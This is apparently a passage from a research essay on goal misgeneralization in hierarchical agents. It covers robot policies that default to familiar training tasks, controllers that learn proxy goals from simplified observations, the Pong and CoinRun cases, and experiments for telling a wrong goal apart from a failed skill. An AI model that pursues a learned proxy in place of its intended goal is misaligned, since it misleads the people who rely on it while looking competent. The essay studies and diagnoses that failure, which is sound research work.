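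They also classified what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the scene's original task but sometimes another task from training. In 27% it did what the change required, at least approximately, and in only 4% its movements became incoherent. π0.5 adapted its movements to the scene, although the results of Zhou and colleagues might suggest that it merely replays stored ones. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm reached in all nine trials for the object that had taken the old target's place, and adjusted to its new position. Such a skill is competent in the ordinary sense, but its choice of target depends partly on training and only partly on the instruction.

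### Weakening the default

Fang and colleagues tried to correct the problem with counterfactual action guidance, which leaves the trained model unchanged. At each decision, the system calculates one movement with the instruction, a_cond, and another from the images alone, a_uncond. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

With ω = 1, the model moves as it ordinarily would. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left, towards the old target, based on the images alone, but only 4 cm left when also instructed to fetch an object on the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 9 cm and the arm moves 1 cm left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 18 cm and the arm moves 8 cm right. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depended more on the images. Larger values weakened the default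 further but eventually made the movements inaccurate.

The simpler version gets a_uncond by deleting the instruction from the model's input. A stronger version trains a second model without any instructions.

| Model and method | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no guidance | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, instruction deleted | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5, second model | 21.7% | 36.2% |
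| OpenVLA-OFT, no guidance | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, second model | 2.1% | 41.0% |

For π0.5, the stronger version cut completions of the old task by 24.7 percentage points but raised completions of the new one by only 8.5. If no trial completed both tasks, the share that completed neither rose from about 26% to 42%. In many trials, the guidance therefore stopped the robot from doing the wrong task without getting it to complete the right one. This may be an improvement when a wrong result is worse than no result, but it doesn't make the skill neutral. On real robots, the guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 points. In the three-cup test, the robot went for the requested cup in 7 of the 20 trials with an unfamiliar instruction, compared with 5 before. The guidance can't supply an ability the model lacks, and it makes each decision take 60% to 70% longer.

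More varied training helps too. With two demonstrations of the left cup instead of one, π0.5 picked it up in 4 of 10 trials without guidance and in 8 of 10 with it. Chen and colleagues trained a robot on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction required different movements. With the same number of demonstrations, its success with objects in new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. These pairs train a skill to respond to the scene, but neutrality also requires training in which one scene comes with several instructions.

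The choice of model also matters. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models ignored the instruction and carried out the task they had seen from that angle in training. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, never did. So narrow data don't always produce a default, and designers can't infer neutrality from a model's size or general test scores.

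### Changing the subgoal partway through

In the tests so far, the new instruction came at the start of a trial, but a controller may also change the subgoal while a skill is running. *DeRail* (2026) tested this with five policies that had mastered the old and new tasks separately. When the task changed, the researchers deleted the policy's planned movements and cleared its memory of earlier steps, so that only the current situation could lead it back to the old task.

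The policies did worse when the change came later. In one set of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of trials when the change came at step 10 and in 34.4% when it came at step 25. In CALVIN, another simulated environment, it succeeded in 5.8% of trials when the change came between steps 15 and 21. The arm often continued towards the object it was already near, or drifted into another task from its training. Even after extra training on the instruction "remain still", a policy often grasped an object if its gripper was already close to it.

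Never having started the new task from such a position does not fully explain the policy's failures. A correction similar to counterfactual action guidance, which pushes the arm away from the movements that nearby trained tasks would call for, raised the success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% without retraining, so much of the ability was already present. A skill can thus be close to neutral about goals at the start of a movement and far from neutral in the middle. A controller that waits for each skill to finish avoids many of these situations, while one that issues a new subgoal on a fixed timer may create them.

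The range of subgoals a skill can follow can also be narrower than it looks. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. It hypothesizes that training data limit the ability to follow the second kind, because the instruction usually stays the same throughout a demonstration and may serve only as a label for the task. If so, a skill could pass a neutrality test on "fetch the cup" and "fetch the plate" but ignore "hold it by the handle".

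### What default goals do to the two-layer argument

In the tests above, the robot policies acted as complete agents and took instructions from a person, so the results are evidence of wrong goals in systems without a separate controller. But such a policy would keep its default goals if it served as a skill under a language-model controller.

The effect on the earlier calculation can be large. Suppose the correct object is a new one, and the controller wrongly requests the old one with probability q. A skill with π0.5's scores completes the old task in 96.9% of trials when the controller requests it, which is its average on the standard LIBERO tasks. When the controller requests the new object, the skill completes the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. Ignoring the small chance of fetching the new object by mistake,

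P(wrong result) = 0.969q + 0.609(1 − q)

P(correct result) = 0.132(1 − q)

The table compares this skill with a neutral one that completes any request 96.9% of the time.

| Controller and skill | Wrong result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Always right (q = 0), neutral skill | 0% | 97% |
| Usually wrong (q = 0.8), neutral skill | 78% | 19% |
| Always right (q = 0), skill with a default | 61% | 13% |
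| Usually wrong (q = 0.8), skill with a default | 90% | 3% |

A perfect controller with the biased skill gets 4.6 wrong results for every correct one, slightly worse than a usually mistaken controller with a neutral skill, which gets four. LIBERO-CF is a deliberately hard test, so a typical robot should do better. But an engineer who saw only the results could easily blame the controller for a fault in the skill, and replacing the controller wouldn't fix it.

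A skill's default can also hide a controller's wrong goal. If the old object is correct but the controller requests the new one, the same skill will still fetch the old one in 61% of trials. The controller will then look better in testing than it is, and its mistakes will become more visible once engineers make the skill neutral.

Premise 1 therefore holds only for skills that pass the test in the scenes and for the subgoals where the agent will use them. Premise 4 makes this harder to satisfy, because it supposes that conditions remain familiar to the skills after the shift, and these policies show their defaults most strongly in familiar scenes. In the hospital, the new ward might look so much like the old ones that a navigation skill trained only on trips to the end of the corridor continues to the waiting room, even though the controller correctly asked for the station halfway along.

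## How a controller learns a proxy from a simplified view of the world

Even when every skill is neutral, the controller must select the right subgoal, often with less information than its skills have. For example, a navigation skill may receive camera images and wheel speeds while the controller receives a list of rooms. If φ(s) is the controller's simplified observation of the state s, the controller's policy is π_H(z | φ(s)), while the skill's is still π_L(a | s, z).

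*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses agents of this kind. In its example, each room is one abstract state, the upper policy picks an option for the room, and the option runs until the agent leaves. The value loss of an abstraction is the difference in value between the best policy that uses the full state and the best policy the abstraction allows. Training can't reduce this loss, because the agent can at most reach the best policy the abstraction allows.

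A simplified view can lead to a proxy goal in two ways. φ may merge situations that need different subgoals, so the controller can't tell them apart. Or φ may keep both the feature that defines the intended goal and another that usually accompanies it, and the controller may learn to rely on the wrong one. Better training data can correct reliance on the wrong feature, but only a better φ can separate merged situations.

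### Situations that look the same to the controller

Suppose the hospital robot's controller sees each ward as a row of numbered rooms, with no label for the nurses' station. The station is at the end of the corridor in a share p of the wards and halfway along in the rest. Both layouts produce the same φ(s), so the controller has to request the end with the same probability x in both. Its chance of a wrong choice is

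error = p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest value is at x = 0 or x = 1, which gives

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

If p is 0.99 in training, the best controller always requests the end and is wrong 1% of the time, which its designers may well accept. If the robot then moves to a hospital where the two layouts are equally common, the same controller is wrong 50% of the time, and no further training on this φ can lower that rate. If 80% of the new wards have the station halfway along, the controller is wrong in 80% of them. Retraining could teach it to always request the halfway room, but it would then be wrong in the 20% of wards where the station is at the end.

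A controller with a memory could do better if its earlier observations revealed the layout. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a problem in which they don't, because whenever the agent enters a merged pair of states, it is equally likely to be in either, whatever happened before. Each state has a different correct action, so the agent chooses correctly exactly half the time. If the correct action reached a better state 20% of the time and the wrong one never did, an agent that saw the full state would succeed in 20% of steps and one that saw only φ in 10%. The total loss of the agent that sees only φ grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it is ten times as large after ten times as many episodes. For a standard algorithm that sees the full state, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the same increase would make it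 about three times as large.

The merged states in that problem give identical rewards and differ only in where the actions lead, so a designer who merged states because their rewards matched would see nothing wrong.

Merging states does little harm when they are nearly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) considers four measures of similarity within a tolerance ε and proves an upper bound on the loss for each, which shrinks as ε does. These bounds can be very loose. For one of the measures, with two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0025. The two ward layouts are very different in this sense, because the best subgoal in one is a mistake in the other.

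Whether a merging error counts as goal misgeneralization is debatable. Shah and colleagues require the agent to have the capabilities that the intended goal needs, and a controller that can't tell where the station is arguably lacks one of them. Either way, a bystander would see the agent deliver confidently to the waiting room.

### When the goal and the proxy are both visible

Suppose the designers add a label for the station to the controller's map. The controller now has the information it needs, but if the station is at the end of every training ward, "go to the room labelled as the station" and "go to the last room" still earn the same reward. Which one it learns depends on which is easier for the learning method.

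Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, with a reward that favoured neither feature. They then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way.

Two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, peaking just before the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy had learned to move right. Correcting a controller's critic might therefore leave the controller with a proxy goal.

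### Following the paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents that play Pong from a list of objects. The system describes each object by properties such as its position, computes relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and passes these to an action selector. After training, the researchers converted the action selector into a decision tree to read the reasons for each move.

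The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and at least partly ignored the ball. In the game, the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

The agent scored 17.2 in the ordinary game, where the best possible score is 21. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's score fell to about the level of random play, roughly −21. An agent trained on raw pixels failed in the same way. Maps of the pixels that influenced its moves had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave the misleading impression that it was playing for the right reasons.

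Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with irrelevant details such as colour, and trained a new agent. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent. In another experiment, they gave the agent an extra reward for staying level with the ball, and that agent also learned to play without relying on the opponent.

Deleting an object is a simple correction when the controller works from a list of objects, but it can leave the controller unable to distinguish situations that need different choices. For example, a Pong player that can't see its opponent can't deliberately aim the ball away from it. This did little harm to the agents' performance in Pong, but it might matter against an opponent that is harder to beat.

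In these agents, a single policy chooses every paddle movement and there are no separate skills, so they aren't hierarchical. They show how a policy can learn a proxy from a simplified observation, but that is only part of a controller's situation.

Hiding the opponent is also an imperfect test, because it leaves the agent with no paddle to follow. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) kept the paddle visible but made it stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. The score of a pixel-based agent trained on the ordinary game fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Another agent trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the alteration hadn't made the game too hard. People who had practised on the ordinary game scored −13.7 on it and −12.2 on the altered one. The first agent's low score is consistent with following the paddle, but the score doesn't measure how closely it did so.

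Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with several learning algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. With the idle opponent, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. IMPALA was a weaker player, but its score fell only from 9 to 6, which suggests that the learning method and network can affect how much an agent relies on a proxy.

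They also altered 14 other games, mostly to make them easier, and people improved on 13 of the 15. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that worked from objects, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt them badly. Of these agents, the ones with decision trees did best, losing less than 30% of their score on nine games. An abstracted observation can remove a proxy such as colour by leaving it out, but an agent can still rely on a link between two objects that are both in the list.

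### Collecting keys for their own sake

In Pong the proxy was a way of locating the ball. A controller chooses subgoals, so a more typical mistake would be to keep pursuing one that is no longer useful. In the closest experiment, a maze by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward only for opening chests but learned to collect every key. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

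Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler version in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key could open a chest and was worth one reward. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so only three keys were worth anything. If an agent spends 10 steps collecting each of the other seven keys before it opens the last chest, it delays that reward by 70 steps. With γ = 0.99, the delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.99⁷⁰, or about half.

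In an agent with a critic, picking up a key during training would tend to raise the critic's estimate of future reward, so the agent could get credit for the key before reaching a chest.

Both experiments used a single network. In a two-layer version, the skills would be "fetch a key" and "open a chest", and φ might list the keys in view, the keys held and the chests left. The intended goal requires the controller to stop fetching keys once it holds enough for the remaining chests. The proxy is to fetch a key whenever one is in view, which is simpler and almost always correct in training. If φ left out the number of chests, mazes with many chests and mazes with few could look identical to the controller, which would then face the merging problem as well.

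### How many distinguishing situations training needs

The agent learned to cope with new levels from CoinRun's varied layouts and obstacles, but it did not learn to go to the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels largely corrected this, and moving it in more levels helped further.

The amount of training data needed to distinguish the goal from the proxy varies with the task, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three grid worlds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%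 in the key-and-chest maze and in a maze with cheese usually in the corner. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

### Training on the situations with the most regret

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so a policy can fail in rare situations at little cost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. If V(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ, its regret there is

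G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ can be any distribution of levels. Suppose a policy with the proxy goal loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level, and these make up 1% of training. Its average loss is only 0.005, which imperfect training might not remove. An adversary would choose nothing but distinguishing levels and raise the loss to 0.5.

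The researchers prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible result when deployed, whatever mix of levels it meets there. A policy able to see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level.

In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them more often. In the maze with cheese usually in the corner, every version the researchers tried was robust when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it the true best score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three grid worlds at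 every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create them.

Designers rarely know the best possible score, so the practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in the level so far. In the key-and-chest maze, an agent with the proxy goal rarely does well even once in a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. The estimate is therefore too low, the level appears to have little regret, and the program rarely selects it. ACCEL did worse in this maze than ordinary training.

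The theorem also assumes that the policy sees the whole level. If it doesn't, the guarantee weakens by the lowest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve with the same observations. If a wrong choice counts as a loss of 1, that regret is 0.5 for the controller whose map doesn't label the station. Minimax-regret training would teach this controller to request each room half the time, so it would be wrong in 50% of the original wards instead of 1%.

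### How more variety can create a new proxy

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that how variety is distributed across the training data matters as well as how much there is. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separately collected datasets. Each dataset had little variety and looked little like the others, so a policy could use the camera view to infer which dataset a scene resembled and therefore which tasks were likely. In one simulated test, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset.

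Their measure of the link between tasks and viewpoints runs from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of the tasks and the viewpoints within each of the two datasets, assuming that tasks and viewpoints are independent inside each one. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third. The link doesn't reach zero because the viewpoint still identifies the dataset. If both datasets covered the same tasks and viewpoints in the same proportions, the viewpoint would carry no information about the task.

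The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with the model π0. They trained it on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the viewpoints. The model succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the task it associated with the viewpoint. When they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, even though the new recordings showed neither of the swapped combinations. Adding computer-generated images of the original scenes from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

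Adding viewpoints to the training data made generalization worse when the viewpoint depended on the task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small robot model, then fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

These robot policies had no separate controller, so the results are indirect evidence about two-layer agents. But they show that variation is useful only if it occurs independently of other features the policy can see.

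### Varying the controller's choices

In a two-layer agent, designers can vary the conditions in which the skills work without varying the controller's correct choice. If the hospital robot makes one delivery in each of 10,000 wards with different floors, lighting and door handles, and each delivery takes five skill calls, the skills get 50,000 varied attempts. But if the station is always at the end, the controller never gets a situation that distinguishes going to the station from going to the end. The table shows how other training sets would change what the controller can learn, assuming its map includes the type of floor.

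| Training wards | What the controller can learn |
|---|---|
| The station is always at the end, and the floors, lighting and handles vary. | "Go to the end" is correct in every ward. |
| The station is halfway along in 1,000 wards, and these are the only ones with carpet. | "Go halfway along on carpet, otherwise go to the end" is correct in every ward. |
| The station is halfway along in 1,000 wards, carpet is equally common in both layouts, and the map labels the station. | "Go to the end" fails in 1,000 wards, while following the label is correct in all of them. |
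| The wards are the same, but the map doesn't label the station. | "Go to the end" is still the best available rule and fails in 1,000 wards. |

Varying only the floors, lighting and handles would still make the skills more reliable. By the earlier calculation, the robot would then complete more deliveries to the waiting room in wards where the station was somewhere else.

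## Experiments that separate a wrong goal from a failed skill

When a two-layer agent fails, an investigator can replace one layer with a version known to be correct and rerun the task. If the failure disappears, the fault was probably in the replaced layer. Researchers call the replacement an oracle, and in a simulator it is usually a program with access to the full state.

The hospital robot illustrates the results such a test would give. Its controller chooses the wrong destination 80% of the time. Each skill call succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot completes 59% of its trips. The table shows the share of correct deliveries for each combination of layers.

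| | Learned skills | Oracle skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned controller** | 12% | 20% |
| **Oracle controller** | 59% | 100% |

How much fixing one layer helps depends on whether the other layer works. An engineer who swapped in oracle skills but kept the faulty controller would gain 8 percentage points and might conclude that the skills hardly matter. With a correct controller, the same swap would add 41 points.

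### Replacing the controller

In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested HIQL, a two-layer system that learns entirely from recorded movements. Its controller proposes a state to reach within the next k steps, and its skill chooses the actions. HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of eight difficult maze tasks. Success rose to around 90% when they kept the skill but replaced the controller with a program that always set the target to the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path.

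They traced the bad subgoals to the value function V(s, g), which estimates how close state s is to goal g. The controller imitates the recorded movements and gives each one the weight

exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)])

where β is a positive constant. Movements that raise V therefore count for more. Along the best route V should rise all the way, and near the goal it did. Far from the goal, the learned V often fell where it should have risen, so the controller gave too little weight to movements in the right direction.

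Such errors are easy to make far from the goal because the true differences in value are small there. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true value at d steps from the goal is −(1 − 0.99^d)/0.01. Moving from 25 steps away to the goal raises it by about 22, but moving from 1,000 steps away to 975 raises it by only about 0.001. The skill learned from the same value function but worked well because its targets were always close.

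*GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case, a robot that folds laundry. The controller predicts from camera images where the gripper should be at the end of the next phase of the task, and the skill receives this position as a heat map laid over its own images. The skill had learned from robot demonstrations that included folding shirts and baby clothes, but never towels. After the controller learned about towels from videos of people folding them, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials. Success rose to 90% with the same skill when the researchers instead trained the controller on 25 demonstrations by the robot.

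The researchers call the second controller an oracle, but it is a learned model that can make mistakes, so perfect subgoals might do better still. The 40% is also rough. In the main experiment, 30 trials with the first controller gave 36.7%, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Still, the improvement is large, and it fits premise 4 of the argument about two-layer agents. The skill worked on a new kind of object, but the controller performed poorly. The researchers' explanation is that it was trained on images of human hands and was now given images of a gripper.

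In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a controller to LeWorldModel, a system that plans by predicting how its actions will change a compact encoding of the camera image, and kept the original planner unchanged as the skill. In PushT, one of their tasks, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position. For goals 50 steps away, the agent succeeded 73.3% of the time with true subgoals, which were encodings of later moments in an expert demonstration. With the controller's subgoals, it succeeded 38.7% of the time if the controller kept replanning and 42.0% if it planned only once. Without a controller, the original planner did better than both, at 52.7%.

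The comparison is approximate, because the 73.3% comes from a separate diagnostic run and the other figures are the best from a search over settings. But the researchers found a plausible cause. The controller searches for a sequence of large moves that its model predicts will end near the goal. For plans with two subgoals, the researchers compared the predicted subgoals with the states in the demonstration. With the demonstrator's own moves, the squared error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With the moves that the search chose, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The search had found plans that were predicted to end very close to the goal but began with a subgoal of little use to the skill. Restricting the search to moves resembling those in the training data raised success to 48.7%, or to 64.0% if the agent also kept to its first plan.

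### Replacing the skills

The reverse experiment puts perfect skills under a learned controller. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 870 household tasks in two simulators, where every controller directs the same rule-based skills. The navigation skill computes a path from a map. The manipulation skills update the object's position or state directly, without simulating the physics. The controller gets camera images and a broad instruction, for example to inspect a room, clean any dishes that need it and put them away.

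The researchers tested eight models that read images and text. The best score was 50.5% in one simulator and 35.1% in the other. The controller is responsible for most of the failed tasks, because skills fail only when the benchmark deliberately makes them fail. It does this in some tasks, and the controller is supposed to notice and recover.

Wei and colleagues then gave two of the models a written memory of what they had seen and a check on the result of each action. Success rose by 11.1 to 28.6 points without retraining. Much of the shortfall therefore came from forgotten information and unnoticed failures. A controller with a proxy goal would probably gain less, because remembering where the dishes are doesn't change which dishes it tries to clean.

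Both kinds of substitution depend on the quality of the oracle. *LERa* (2025), a study of how robots replan, tested correct plans together with near-perfect execution. In two simulators, this combination succeeded every time as long as nothing in the scene had changed. In a third, it succeeded only about 75% of the time, because the plans ignored objects hidden in containers and could send the agent to an empty drawer for a knife. An investigator who assumed a ceiling of 100% there would have blamed a learned layer for failures that occurred even with both oracles in place.

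The layers may also have adapted to each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a controller can learn strange behaviour to compensate for an unreliable skill, and recommends testing the skills on their own before blaming the controller. Suppose the hospital robot always stops a metre short of its target, and its controller has learned to request a point a metre beyond the counter. With an oracle controller, which would request the counter itself, the robot would stop a metre short, and with oracle skills it would go a metre too far. Either substitution would make the robot perform worse, even though its original controller has the intended goal.

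### When the skills are the weaker layer

In other experiments, a better controller hardly helped. *LADDER* (2026) presents a benchmark of 145 tabletop tasks of 1 to 10 pick-and-place steps each. In one group of systems, a vision-language model breaks the instruction into steps and passes them to a learned robot policy. The two best succeeded in about 25% of episodes. The researchers then supplied the correct steps and used the simulator to check when each was complete. Success rose only to 29.6%. In a separate test without a robot, the best models broke down 93.1% of the instructions correctly.

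Changing the skills made a bigger difference. A system that kept the same vision-language model but used programmed movements such as picking, placing and pushing succeeded in 40.1% of episodes. Another, which used GPT-6 Astra to choose the movements, reached 62.0%. Both also received exact depth measurements from the simulator, so the movements may not explain all of the improvement.

The results also show that multiplying single-step success rates can overestimate performance on longer tasks. The learned policies completed 85.4% of single-step tasks. If steps were independent, they would complete five in a row 45% of the time, but they did so only 11.1% of the time, even with correct steps and perfect checks. The systems often spent so long retrying early steps that they never reached the later ones. According to *LADDER*, the policy spent most of its time moving aimlessly while trying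 to reach an object, which is a capability failure with no sign of another goal.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, found a similar pattern on a real, inexpensive robot arm. They ran four policies on four tasks, and 181 of the 320 trials failed. Depending on the policy, 91% to 100% of the failures involved an unstable grasp, and 46% to 98% involved a mismatch between the state of the task and what the policy seemed to assume. The researchers say they assigned one main cause to each failed trial, but these shares add up to well over 100%, so many trials evidently have more than one label.

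Their policies had no separate controller, and the researchers labelled the failures without replacing any component. A fumbled grasp can also hide a wrong choice, as it did for the two hospital robots stuck at the same door. In one task, the robot had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others. The policies failed in 77 of 80 trials, and 75 of those failures involved an unstable grasp. We can't tell from that label whether a robot with a steadier grip would have sorted the blocks correctly.

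These studies are good evidence that poor execution is often the larger problem in current robots, but weak evidence about how often controllers learn proxy goals. Most instructions in *LADDER* name every object to be moved, and its controller is a general-purpose model that didn't have to infer the goal from rewards. HIQL's controller had to learn from recordings alone, and the towel-folding controller from a few dozen videos. Which layer is weaker probably depends on how far each has to generalize beyond its training.

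### Scoring an agent on the proxy goal

Oracle substitution can locate a fault in the controller, but it can't show whether the controller has a coherent wrong goal or just chooses subgoals inaccurately. The scattered hospital controller described earlier picks the station 20% of the time and each of eight wrong rooms 10% of the time. It is right as often as the controller with the proxy goal, so oracle substitution would give the same percentages as in the first table.

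An investigator can tell a wrong goal from a failed skill by also counting deliveries to the end of the corridor in wards where the station is elsewhere.

| Layers | Deliveries to the end, proxy goal | Deliveries to the end, scattered choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, learned skills | 59% | 6% |
| Learned controller, oracle skills | 100% | 10% |
| Oracle controller, either set of skills | 0% | 0% |

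In proxy scoring, the investigator writes the suspected proxy as a second reward function, which plays no part in training, and scores the agent on both rewards in situations where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. A low score on the intended goal with a high score on the proxy indicates goal misgeneralization. Low scores on both indicate a capability failure or pursuit of a proxy nobody thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the method in their grid worlds, which have no separate controller, and the proxy scores suggested that the agents had kept enough ability to pursue the proxy. Fang and colleagues did something similar for robot skills by counting completions of the old task as well as the new one.

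The investigator also needs to know what score an agent would get by accident, so Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun agent with a policy that couldn't see coins.

The HIQL, towel-folding and LeWorldModel studies each found a specific cause for the bad subgoals, and none was a proxy goal. But these studies didn't measure how well the agents did on a proxy goal. For instance, HIQL's failed runs might have tended to end in the parts of the maze that were most common in the recordings. Noisy values make this less likely but don't rule it out.

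### Agents and devices

Proxy scoring requires a guess about the proxy. With their agents-and-devices test, Langosco and colleagues instead consider many goals at once and check whether any of them explains a path better than a fixed set of reactions does. They tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid and gave every accessible square equal weight as a possible goal.

For each goal, they calculated the path's probability for an agent that makes some share of its moves at random and otherwise takes the best step towards that goal. They averaged this probability over all shares from 0 to 1, and then over the goals. A device detects only what kind of square it is facing, such as a wall or an empty square, and has a fixed action for each kind. They also averaged the path's probability over all possible devices.

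The table gives −log p for four kinds of scripted path, so a lower number means a more probable path.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to a goal that has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
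| Random moves, except along one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

A path to the wrong place scores as high as a path to the right one, because the test detects only that there is some goal. To find out which, the same calculation can rank the candidates by

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

For the third path, this should favour the goal's old position. In large environments, though, even drawing up a sensible list of candidate goals is hard.

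In a two-layer agent, the test result can also depend on which layer's record is used. Suppose the hospital robot's controller always requests the end of the corridor, whatever it observes. The robot's path looks goal-directed, but only because the navigation skill gets it there efficiently from any starting point. Modeling the controller as a very simple device would perfectly explain its own record, which is the same request repeated.

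Blocking a corridor could show whether the controller has a goal or only a habit. If the only other route starts at a side door that the navigation skill can't find by itself, a controller with the goal of reaching the end of the corridor would request the side door first, while one with only a habit would repeat its usual request and leave the robot at the barrier. The difference matters because a controller that can work around obstacles will deliver to the wrong room in more wards.

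### Two proxies in one agent

A single trained agent may have more than one proxy goal. The CoinRun agent's policy had learned to move right, while its critic assigned high value to the end wall. The agent walked straight through a permeable wall, whereas a policy that followed the critic would have kept it at the wall or brought it back. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's goal as a proxy of a proxy and point out that a policy could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the correct values.

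Many controllers learn with the help of a critic or a value function, so an investigator must specify which part to replace. If the finished controller runs without its critic, a perfect critic would change nothing until the controller was trained further. If the controller chooses subgoals by comparing their estimated values, a perfect critic could correct it at once. Because the critic may not determine the agent's behavior, proxy scoring should use what the agent does. The critic's estimates alone would have suggested that the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the wall.

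### An experiment that combines the designs

No published experiment appears to combine both substitutions with proxy scoring in an agent that has a separate controller. The studies of HIQL and LeWorldModel replaced the controller but didn't score a proxy, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored a proxy in agents with only one layer. CoinRun would be a good environment for such an experiment because its proxy is already well understood.

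*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) describes a suitable way to build the agent. The researchers froze a set of learned skills and then trained a controller, using only sparse rewards, to choose a new skill every H steps. Their results also show that the skills need suitable data. One of the methods they compared did well with recordings of purposeful navigation but failed completely with low-quality exploratory ones.

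The experiment would have four steps:

1. **Train the skill.** In levels without coins, one goal-conditioned skill practises reaching positions chosen evenly from everywhere within reach. If it passes a neutrality test, the researchers freeze it.
2. **Train the controller.** In 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the controller sees the screen and chooses a target position every H steps. It is rewarded only when the agent touches the coin.
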